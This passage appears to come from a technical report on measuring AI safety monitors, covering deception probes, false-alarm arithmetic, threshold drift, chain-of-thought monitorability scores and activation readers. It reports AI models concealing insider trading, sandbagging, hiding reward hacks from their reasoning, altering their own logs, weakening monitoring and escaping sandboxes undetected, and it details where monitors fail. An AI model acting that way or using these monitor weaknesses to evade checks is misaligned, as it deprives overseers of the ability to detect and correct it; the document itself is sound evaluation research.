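Researchers have reported a result at a fixed threshold, as well as an AUROC, for the best-known deception probe. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B using two simple datasets. One paired instructions to be honest or deceptive with plain statements of fact. The other contained short role-playing scenarios in which a character had a reason to lie. They tested the probes in more realistic settings, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation.

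The probe's AUROCs on the test sets ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe detected 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still concluded that this performance was not good enough for a robust defence.

The 1% figure calls for caution because it applies only to chat unrelated to deception. According to Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), a short summary of the work, the probe fires far less on such chat, which suggests that it partly detects text *about* deception. It also fired on honest confessions of earlier deception. It might therefore flag an agent for admitting that it hid a failed run, even though its developer wants it to make such admissions.

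The probe trained on role-playing separated deceptive from honest responses well within the test scenarios, but it couldn't tell deceptive responses from ordinary chat. A threshold low enough to catch the deceptive responses would also have flagged much of the ordinary traffic. An AUROC calculated only within the test scenarios would not have shown this.

Recall also depended heavily on how the threshold was calculated. When Cooney and colleagues tried to replicate the work, they could match the published recall only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The probe's score for a response is the average of its token scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1% of the chat responses' averages exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the chat responses and used the value that 1% of the individual token scores exceeded. With the threshold corrected, recall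 on the role-playing test set fell from 96% to 73.2%. AUROC is calculated without a threshold, so checking it would not have revealed the error.

### One real case in 100,000 sessions

Suppose the probe's 95% detection rate and 1% false positive rate carried over to the developer's coding agent, which runs 10 million sessions and deceives someone in 100 of them. The probe would catch 95 of the 100. It would also flag 1% of the other 9,999,900 sessions, about 100,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

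The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If *r* is recall, *f* the false positive rate and *π* the base rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When real cases are this rare, precision depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *π*:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real cases caught | Precision | Review time at 10 minutes a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99,999 | 95 | 0.09% | 16,700 hours |
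| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% | 1,700 hours |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% | 180 hours |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | 49% | 33 hours |

The table optimistically assumes 95% recall throughout. In *AgentDecept*, halving the probe's false positive rate reduced its true positives by two-thirds.

Scores that combine precision and recall, such as F1, hide this problem if real cases are much more common in the test set than in deployment. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids F1 because F1 changes with the share of harmful cases. The probe in the first row would have an F1 of 0.97 on a test set that was half deceptive, but only 0.002 on the 10 million sessions.

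### Alarms that add up over a session

A false positive rate also has to say what it is a rate *of*. Many monitors score every step an agent takes, and a single alarm sends the session to a reviewer. If each of *n* steps has an independent chance *f* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a 1% false alarm rate per step and 100 steps per session, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The developer would review over 6 million of its 10 million sessions. To keep the rate per session at 1%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%.

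Steps in the same session share a topic and a style, so their alarms usually aren't independent. Gao points out that the rate per session can be anywhere from *f* to *nf*, or 1% to 100% in this example. The developer can't calculate the rate per session from the rate per step and has to measure it on whole sessions.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues set the false positive rate per turn but counted recall per run, which makes the results look better than if both were measured per run. Runs averaged 16 turns, so the probe had many chances to catch a deceptive run, but it also had many chances to flag a clean one. If the turns were independent, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate per turn would flag about 15% of clean runs, and one with a 2% rate would flag about 28%.

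Averaging the scores over a session, as the developer's probe does over a response, keeps alarms from accumulating. But one deceptive step can then go undetected among hundreds of honest ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found both problems when they tested probes for detecting requests that would help with cyberattacks. They hid such requests in very long prompts full of code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of them. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens missed none, but it also flagged 82% of harmless prompts of similar length. The design they selected takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then uses the highest average. It missed 3% of the hidden requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

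### How many clean samples it takes

Suppose the developer wants to claim a false positive rate below 0.001%, and the probe raises no alarm on *n* clean sessions. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no alarms would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The developer can rule out a value of *p* with 95% confidence once this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The rule of three says that if a monitor raises no alarms in n clean sessions, its false alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean sessions without an alarm, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000.

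A probe whose true rate exactly met the 0.001% target would pass such a test, with no alarms in 300,000 sessions, only 5% of the time. A probe with a rate ten times lower would pass about 74% of the time. If there is a single alarm, the developer needs about 474,000 sessions to support the same claim.

The same arithmetic applies when the developer uses the clean sessions to choose the threshold. If engineers set the threshold at the highest score among 300,000 clean sessions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.001% of new sessions will exceed it. Gao uses a rule that sets no threshold unless there are enough samples. In one of his tests, on agents using business software, a probe had an AUROC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent clean cases. Even a 10% limit on false positives requires 29, so the rule set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao warns against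 reporting the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

Both calculations assume that the samples are independent and come from the same traffic as the sessions the probe will monitor. Steps from the same session aren't independent, so 300,000 steps from 3,000 sessions don't count as 300,000 samples. The samples also have to be free of deception, which is hard to ensure when they come from real traffic. At the base rate above, 300,000 random sessions would contain about three real deceptions. If one of them had the highest score, the engineers would set the threshold at its score and miss any deception that scored lower. Someone therefore has to investigate the highest-scoring sessions before the engineers set the threshold.

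### Which harmless cases to test on

Ordinary traffic should make up most of the clean sample, because most false alarms will come from it if the probe is even slightly too sensitive. But it contains few of the cases that look most like the real thing. Researchers call these hard negatives and test on them separately. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts collect harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers carried out the Equifax breach of 2017. They also generated longer conversations that discuss security without ever turning malicious. These are the shares of harmless requests that their selected probe flagged, next to a version of Gemini prompted to do the same job:

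| Harmless requests | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary requests in very long prompts | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

If 5% of the traffic were short security questions and the rest ordinary short prompts, the probe's overall false-alarm rate would be only 1%, but a third of the false alarms would fall on the security questions. The difficulty of the material can matter as much as its topic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes text classifiers that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of questions in one chemistry exam and 26% in a much harder one. Larger classifiers generally did better.

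For a deception probe, the closest near misses are sessions in which the agent could have deceived someone and didn't. Pramod and colleagues constructed similar pairs for misuse. They took a transcript in which an agent goes along with a harmful request, cut it where the agent commits itself, and had the agent refuse instead. The two versions are identical up to the cut, so a monitor that flags both is responding to the situation rather than to what the agent did. The coding agent's developer could do the same with the agent's failed runs by writing one report that discloses the failure and another that leaves it out.

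Honest confessions and fiction belong in the test set too, because both contain plenty of talk about deceiving people. With fiction, the developer also has to decide in advance what counts as a false alarm, because Smith and colleagues question whether a model playing a liar is deceiving anyone. Honest text that doesn't discuss deception can also cause false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models with odd habits, and another team had to find out which models were deliberately underperforming. Models that overused double negatives or repeated the options in multiple-choice questions set off the deception probes. The investigators could see the cause but found no clean way to correct for it.

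Evaluators can easily leave harmless text in other languages out of the clean data. If that data is all in English and the flagged cases include Zulu text, they can't tell whether the probe has detected harm or just the language.

Training several specialised probes is one way to handle this variety. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single general probe raised AUROC by only 0.032 over a standard one, and that choosing the best probe with hindsight could raise it much more. But every extra probe adds false alarms. Zhang and colleagues added probes for concealment and evasive wording to their false-statement probe, and raised an alarm if any of the three crossed its threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn, this combination caught 35.9% of deceptive runs, compared with 56.8% for the false-statement probe on its own narrower target.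 This is probably because the three probes had to share one allowance of false alarms.

### Thresholds that fail on new data

These rates hold only if the threshold performs in deployment as it did in testing. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, checked this for four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal state and a simpler one that measures how unusual the text is. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions, then applied it to prompts from real users. The detector they studied most closely flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real users' prompts, depending on the model. Chance variation in a sample of 200 would explain rates only up to about 9%.

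Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but then the detector caught far fewer attacks. On Llama 2, its average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The higher recall had depended on false alarms that didn't show up with the curated prompts.

A result of zero false alarms can be just as misleading. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* gives an example from a guardrail that uses text similarity to check AI agents' replies.

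In this 2026 paper, the guardrail flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models at the tested threshold. By the rule of three, the true rate should have been below about 1.6%. On new kinds of task and source document, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of harmless replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. The rule of three accounts only for sampling error, so its bound may not hold when the agents' work changes.

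Gao found a similar change when testing probes that predicted whether an agent would follow instructions an attacker had planted in material it read, an attack called prompt injection. A threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10% of cases gave them in 18.7%. If the data had not changed, a gap that large would have had about a 0.2% chance of occurring. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.922 on the same test but caught none of the 38 real cases at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

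Sometimes the scores still rank cases fairly well and only the threshold is wrong. Cooney and colleagues tested their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe on models trained to lie. With a threshold set on ordinary chat, it did little better than guessing, but its median AUROC was still 0.75, down from 0.91 on prompted lies. A better threshold would have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but finding it would have required labelled lies from those models.

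At other times the scores no longer reliably rank positive cases above negative ones, and then no threshold will help. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. AUROC was at least 0.998 on clean data but fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Training on a wider range of styles brought the average back to about 0.98, even on styles that the probes had not seen. This suggests that the original training data was too narrow and that the activations still contained the signal. A threshold chosen for one style may still fail on another, because a probe's scores can all shift between styles even if its AUROC is high within each one.

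### Cheap probes, costly checks and human reviewers

A developer can send the probe's flags to a more expensive monitor first and have people review only those it confirms. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) combined probes with language models in this way. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. They passed requests with low scores, blocked those with high scores, and used Gemini to classify the ones in between. One such combination made fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

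Their measure of error weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. That weighting may suit a filter whose false alarms block paying customers, but a developer who wants to rule out sabotage would probably choose very different weights.

Suppose a second model reads the roughly 100,000 coding agent sessions that the probe flags. If it confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 0.1% of the false alarms, human reviewers receive about 86 real cases and 100 false ones. The combined false positive rate is 0.001%, and the combined recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

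The 0.1% has to be measured on sessions that the probe flagged. Those sessions include many near misses, and whatever caused the probe's errors may cause errors in the second model too. If the second model wrongly confirmed 5% of them, 5,000 false alarms would remain. A probe's errors can also concentrate in one area. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) set a probe and a separate classifier to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, 0.1%. The probe was nearly as good at stopping attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which a second monitor would then have to clear.

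The number of reviewers ultimately determines how many false alarms the developer can tolerate. If they can handle *K* flags out of *N* clean sessions and *C* real cases, then

f ≤ (K − rC) / N

If the coding agent's developer has time for 1,000 reviews, it can tolerate a false positive rate of at most about 0.009%. Pramod and colleagues first set a limit on false alarms, then look for the highest recall within that limit. A developer that starts by choosing a recall of 95% may need a hundred times as many reviewers as it has.

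### Few real cases, and some kinds always missed

Recall needs its own margin of error, and test sets rarely contain enough real cases to make it small. Of 37 runs with false statements, the *AgentDecept* probe caught 7 at the 1% threshold, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence intervals for recall at the first two thresholds would be roughly 9% to 34% and 41% to 71%. By the rule of three, the result at the 5% threshold would show only that recall was at least 92%, with 95% confidence. To show recall of at least 99% with the same confidence, the probe would have to catch 299 independent cases without a miss.

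Testing a detector on more cases of one kind shows little about how well it catches another kind. The detector that Tehabsim and colleagues studied most closely had an AUROC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks on Llama 3, but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% threshold. Across the four models, the four detectors often missed harmful requests translated into Zulu. At a 1% threshold, no combination of detector and model averaged more than 41.6% recall over the twelve families.

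Some of these failures depend on small differences in the threshold. On Llama 2, the detector's recall for the same family rose from 11% to 100% as the false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a developer who tested only at the higher rate would have reported perfect recall.

Improving a detector on one family of jailbreaks can also make it worse on others. The detector compares each prompt with a stored set of harmless and harmful examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a quarter of the harmful examples with prompts resembling the family of jailbreaks it missed. On Llama 3, recall for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average recall for the other eleven fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change made the detector worse at that family, and average recall for the rest fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. After any such change, the developer has to test every family again.

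The developer won't discover most of the misses during deployment. In the example of 10 million sessions, a probe with 95% recall misses five cases among the roughly 9.9 million sessions it didn't flag. If reviewers read 10,000 of those sessions at random, they would have about a 0.5% chance of finding one of the five. The developer therefore has to estimate recall from cases it has built or planted, which may not resemble real deception.

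A flag can also come too late to prevent anything. In one of the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues use, an agent sends a phishing email, collects passwords, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A monitor that first flags the transcript at message 71 still counts as catching the attack under ordinary recall. Pramod and colleagues count a catch only if the first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm. Their best monitors had an AUROC of 0.95 on attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, but every monitor they tested was poor at flagging those attacks at the right time.

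## Text offered as an account of the model's thinking

A probe gives a reviewer only a number, whereas text seems self-explanatory. A model may write in its chain of thought that it plans to leave out a failed run, and an activation reader may report that the model suspects a test. People are then less inclined to ask whether anyone has validated the text, although it can be fluent and wrong. A chain of thought can at least affect the answer, because the model writes it first and continues from it. A separate model writes an activation reader's text afterwards, so that text never influences what the monitored model does, as Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*.

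### Ratings for legibility and coverage

Much early research asked whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the answer. Nobody can measure this directly without a far better understanding of that process. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, therefore rate two things that a reader can check:

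- Legibility: can the person who asked the question follow the reasoning?
- Coverage: does the text contain all the reasoning that this person would need to reach the same answer?

A language model grades legibility and coverage separately, each from 0 to 4, using a written rubric. For coverage, filler text gets 0 and a complete proof gets 4. A full derivation written in code could therefore score 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

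The grader sees only correct answers to hard problems. On an easy problem, the model might find the answer without writing anything down and then make up a justification. On a problem it gets wrong, muddled text might reflect a lack of ability rather than a lack of openness.

Emmons and colleagues first tried the grader on a chemistry problem. They took a chain of thought that a person had judged perfect and either replaced its explanations with increasingly flowery language or deleted more and more of the derivation. The grades came out as expected, but the researchers had used the same examples to improve the grader's prompt, so this wasn't an independent test. They then automatically damaged a larger set of real chains of thought. Translating them into an invented language or a simple code cut legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Removing reasoning steps lowered coverage but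 often left legibility high. This is fairly good evidence that the ratings respond to the right kinds of damage and distinguish between them.

Five models from 2025 scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage. Results were similar when Emmons and colleagues replaced the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, although two models from one family may well share blind spots. Scores this close to the maximum can hardly separate one good model from another. The ratings are more useful as an early warning, since a developer would notice if coverage fell from 99% to 80% after a change in training. Emmons and colleagues recommend them for this purpose and say they don't replace tests on models that are trying to evade a monitor.

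Coverage also depends only on the text and its reader. A model could copy its answer from a hint in the prompt and then write a complete, correct derivation. The derivation would earn full marks for coverage because a person could follow it to the same answer, but nobody reading it would learn that the model had used the hint.

### Planting a hint

For other scores, researchers plant a possible cause of the model's answer. They ask the model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is A. If the hint changes the answer, a monitor reading the chain of thought should be able to tell that the hint had this effect.

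MonitorBench, a benchmark from 2026, uses this design for many of its tasks. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give its formula, which they calculate separately for each question. In the version where the hinted answer is the correct one, it amounts to this:

effect = (share of runs correct with the hint) − (share correct without it)

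R = effect / (share correct with the hint)

score = (share of correct hinted runs that the monitor attributes to the hint) / R, with a maximum of 1

Suppose researchers run a model 100 times each way on a question whose answer is A:

| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 100 | 100 |
| Runs that answer A | 20 | 80 |
| Runs that the monitor attributes to a hint | 10 | 48, all of which answer A |

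The effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so R = 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This means the hint caused the answer in at least 60 of the 80 correct runs. The monitor flagged 48 of the 80, or 0.60, so the score is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80.

Nobody knows which 60 runs the hint changed, so the score can only compare totals. If the monitor had flagged 60 of the 80 runs, it would have scored a perfect 1. But those 60 might include all 20 runs that would have been correct anyway and only 40 of the 60 that the hint changed, in which case recall would be 67%.

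The formula also has no penalty for false alarms. Researchers at OpenAI had proposed a score in December 2025 that does. They called it g-mean², and Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, define it as

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is recall, and the true negative rate is 1 minus the false positive rate. If all 48 flags in the example fell on runs that the hint changed, recall is 48/60 = 0.80. The monitor also wrongly flagged 10 of the 100 runs without a hint. If those runs serve as the negative cases, the true negative rate is 0.90 and g-mean² is 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run would score 1 under MonitorBench's formula and 0 under this one.

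A monitor that ignores the text and flags half of all runs at random has an expected g-mean² of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 0.25 is roughly the baseline for guessing. The highest averages that Xiong and colleagues report for two small models, under four training regimes each, range from 0.39 to 0.64. If recall and the true negative rate were equal, a score of 0.64 would mean 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate.

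The score also gives equal weight to recall and the false positive rate, which rarely suits a deployed monitor. A monitor with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate scores 0.98, and one with 90% recall and a 0.001% false positive rate scores 0.90. A developer monitoring millions of sessions would prefer the second because it raises a thousandth as many false alarms.

### How much depends on luck and on the monitor

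Wang and colleagues ran each test item four times and averaged the score over questions where the hint had raised the success rate. With so few runs, luck alone can make a useless hint look effective. If a model is right half the time with or without the hint, four runs each way will show a higher success rate with the hint on 36% of questions by chance. A monitor that correctly ignores the hint then scores 0 on each of those questions.

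To reduce this problem, Xiong and colleagues left out cases where the hint changed the model's output less than 5% of the time. In April 2026 OpenAI released most of its test sets, along with code for g-mean² and a new filter. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that this "cross-fit" filter makes the estimates less sensitive to cases dominated by noise. Cross-fitting usually means selecting cases with one part of the data and scoring them with another, so that the same lucky run can't affect both.

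Monitorability scores also depend on the choice of monitor. Xiong and colleagues calculate monitorability from one monitor's error rates, although they treat it as a property of the model, regardless of the monitor's ability. A better monitor would get a higher score from the same text. EleutherAI's contest entry showed that better prompting alone can make a large difference.

Wang and colleagues had three judge models assess the same logic task, and all three agreed in over 90% of cases. This is reassuring, but it covers only one of their eight tasks, and judges can agree and still be wrong. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses a stronger design, in which three monitors score every model before and after training, with two versions of g-mean². Readers can therefore see any disagreement between the monitors about whether training helped.

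*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that several companies report how often their monitors catch harmful behaviour, but that they have no standard benchmark for comparing these figures. It also proposes that they disclose uplift, which is how much better a monitor detects harmful behaviour when it reads the chain of thought than when it reads only the actions. Without that comparison, a high detection rate might mean only that the misbehaviour was obvious from the agent's actions.

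### Whether the scores agree

Xiong and colleagues compared g-mean² across subjects as they trained their two models. Versions of a model that scored high on science questions tended to score high on code and general questions too, but the relationship was weaker for mathematics, where many of the questions used different interventions. Scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to how well the model did the tasks. This supports the score, because a measure of monitorability shouldn't turn out to measure capability, as the dominant factor in benchmark scores did.

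When g-mean² rose during training, the model usually paid more attention to its prompt and gave less varied responses. Its answers did not depend more strongly on its reasoning, and attention from the answer to the reasoning often fell. The score may therefore partly measure a habit of mentioning whatever is in the prompt. This habit would help a monitor find a planted hint, but not a motive that the model acquired in training, because that motive isn't in the prompt.

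The two families of score also seem to give conflicting results on hard problems. Emmons and colleagues find almost complete coverage on them, and cite earlier work arguing that a model has to write out its reasoning when a task is too difficult to do without it. Xiong and colleagues find lower g-mean² on harder tasks. The studies used different models, so the comparison is loose, but both findings could easily be true. A hint lets a model skip the work that a hard question would otherwise require, and coverage doesn't measure whether the model skipped it.

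*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring sometimes failed even when the model had to reason in writing to reach its answer. This undercuts a narrower claim that many people would like to rely on, that a chain of thought is trustworthy whenever the model needs it. The paper rederives OpenAI's score and adds a version that requires the text to reveal an influence only in those cases. It also concedes that researchers have no precise definition of the "key" factors a chain of thought should mention, and would need much better interpretability methods to identify them.

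### From planted hints to real misconduct

A safety case depends on whether a monitor would notice sabotage or deception. Exam questions with hints are very different from either, and there is little evidence that results on them predict whether a monitor would notice such behavior. Xiong and colleagues include a test in which models conceal their abilities. When they trained one model on science questions alone, its score on that test fell substantially, while its score on hinted science questions fell only slightly. A developer who checked only the science questions would have underestimated the loss.

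Some evidence comes from misbehaviour that nobody planted. Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of what happens when training puts pressure on the chain of thought. The analysis used a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, and looked at reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. During the run, signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

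If the signs of hacking in the solutions track the number of hacks, for every 1,000 hacks at the start there were about 1,260 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who measured only how often the model talked about hacking would have concluded that training was fixing the problem. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

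OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. How reassuring this is depends on the smallest loss the scores could have detected, which can't be determined from tests with planted hints alone.

OpenAI has also reported agents that tried to alter their own logs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agents wrote about this openly in their reasoning. These are real incidents of the kind that a safety case would rely on a monitor to catch, so the result is encouraging. But investigators are more likely to find an incident if the agent wrote about it, so known incidents will include few that left no trace in the reasoning.

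A developer can bring the planted-hint test closer to the claim in its safety case by planting a motive instead of an answer. For the coding agent that sometimes leaves failed runs out of its reports, the developer could add a remark to the instructions in half of the test sessions that nobody will check the logs. If the share of reports with an omission rises from 5% without the remark to 20% with it, the remark is responsible for at least three-quarters of the omissions in the sessions that included it. The developer can then count how many of the omissions in those sessions a monitor attributes to the lack of checking. The motive still comes from the prompt, but the behaviour is the one that the safety case is about.

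### Monitorability over time

A score from one model may not apply to its successor. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the UK's AISI and concluded in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) that chains of thought were the most informative signal available to monitors, but that this signal was under significant pressure and white-box methods were not mature enough to replace it.

In November, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for causes. They didn't measure detection directly, but used two stand-ins:

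- Capability without a chain of thought: how well the model solves problems when it can't write out its reasoning.
- Controllability: how well the model follows instructions about what its chain of thought should contain.

Models became more capable without a chain of thought as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers put much of their effort into lowering it. Some changes in architecture also improved this capability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could both increase controllability. The OpenAI study calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles outside evidence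 for the link with perplexity and asks all the leading developers to publish their figures.

Findings about controllability have changed quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI described low controllability as good news and reported that it fell rapidly with further training after the initial stage. By November, the company had found kinds of training that increase it. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher controllability than any model current in October, but that nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

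Looped models pass each token through the same layers several times, which allows more computation without more text. People suspect that this architecture, among others, makes written reasoning less necessary. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang took a small looped model that normally uses four passes and told it not to mention the hint it was given. With eight passes, its MonitorBench score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, and by a smaller amount on engineering questions. They kept only questions where the hint had an effect at every setting, so chance is less of a concern. The other five tasks showed no such decline, so an average over all eight would have hidden most of the effect. The looped models they compared with ordinary ones were not systematically harder to monitor.

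AISI published its own measurements on 2 December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many properties that monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than they expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

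This undermines an assumption behind the coverage rating. GPT-6 Astra may not need writing to solve a problem that a model with a limit of 6 minutes could solve only in writing. Its derivation could then be a justification made up after the fact, while the rating might stay at 99%. Anyone who uses the rating has to keep choosing harder problems and checking that the model can't solve them without a chain of thought.

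Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions. For some arguments, ability is the right thing to measure. If a harmful plan needs more reasoning than a model can do without writing it down, the developer can argue that some of it would have to appear in the text. But that argument covers a shrinking range of plans, and the failures on necessary reasoning mean that the text may still not be enough for a monitor.

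In another test, AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can reach. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The test did not cover monitoring of chains of thought, but it does mean that developers can't simply rely on monitoring actions instead if written reasoning becomes less informative.

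The tests may be losing validity because models increasingly recognise them. In 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor. A monitorability score might therefore be higher or lower in a test the model recognises than in ordinary use.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline in monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training method that rewards a chain of thought for carrying information about the model's output, and that needs no labels or monitor. They tested it on three model organisms whose reasoning other training had made less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. Developers who use such a method will need a separate test of whether it worked, because a score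 that training optimises may rise for reasons unrelated to detecting misconduct.

### What activation readers learn to do

If a model stops writing down what matters, developers would like to read it from the activations. In a natural language autoencoder, Denamganaï calls the copy of the model that describes an activation *h* the verbaliser, and the copy that rebuilds *h* from the text *z* the reconstructor. After their initial training on ordinary summaries, further training minimises

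average of [1 − cos(reconstruction from *z*, *h*)]

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Each reconstruction is compared only with its own target. Training does not require the text to rule out a different description of the same activation.

An Activation Oracle is a single model, fine-tuned from a copy of the monitored model to answer questions about an activation inserted into its prompt. Researchers train it on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden system prompt contained or which words came next. It has no reconstruction score, and its output depends on the question. The logit lens, an older method, needs no training. It treats the activation as if it had come from the monitored model's last layer and lists the words that model would then be most likely to produce.

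Other researchers have since audited the developers' score, the fraction of variance explained, by adding a sentence to the text or reversing one of its claims to test whether the reconstruction depends on the text's content. Such audits can show that the text carries information about the activation, but not that a reader will get the right information from it.

### Why reconstruction can't certify the words

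Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score, however high, can show that the text is accurate as a person would read it. Suppose a verbaliser correctly writes "the model suspects a test" in some places and "the model is planning a meal" in others. If the verbaliser swaps the two phrases everywhere and the reconstructor first swaps them back, the reconstructions and the score stay the same. But whenever the model suspects a test, a person reading the text would now believe it is planning a meal.

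The general argument is short. Let *π* be any rule that replaces each text with a different one and never gives two texts the same replacement. The new verbaliser writes *π(z)* instead of *z*, and the new reconstructor applies the reverse rule *π⁻¹* first:

new reconstruction = AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z) = old reconstruction

AR stands for the original reconstructor. The two systems rebuild every activation identically, so any score calculated from the reconstructions is the same for both. Whether the words are true depends instead on whether the verbaliser and the reader use them in the same way.

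The proof doesn't show that real readers swap their words around, and learning from ordinary summaries first makes a wholesale swap unlikely. But Denamganaï cites a milder case in which researchers started an autoencoder off with implausible claims. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard autoencoder, but judges found only about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

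The developers advise using other methods to confirm the text's claims, which is consistent with the proof. The proof shows that a safety case cannot substitute a high reconstruction score for that confirmation.

### Telling a true account from a close false one

Denamganaï then tested directly whether the text helps someone decide what is true. The monitored models were Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, each with its published autoencoder. The test used 96 real chatbot conversations for Qwen and 93 for Gemma. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short account that the transcript supported, then wrote fluent alternatives by changing one or two claims to things that weren't in the transcript. Monitors had to rank the true account above the alternatives, using the activation, the reader's text or the transcript.

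An altered account may sound slightly unnatural, so a monitor could sometimes pick the true one with no evidence at all. Denamganaï therefore gave each monitor shuffled evidence as a control, and scored the improvement over that floor:

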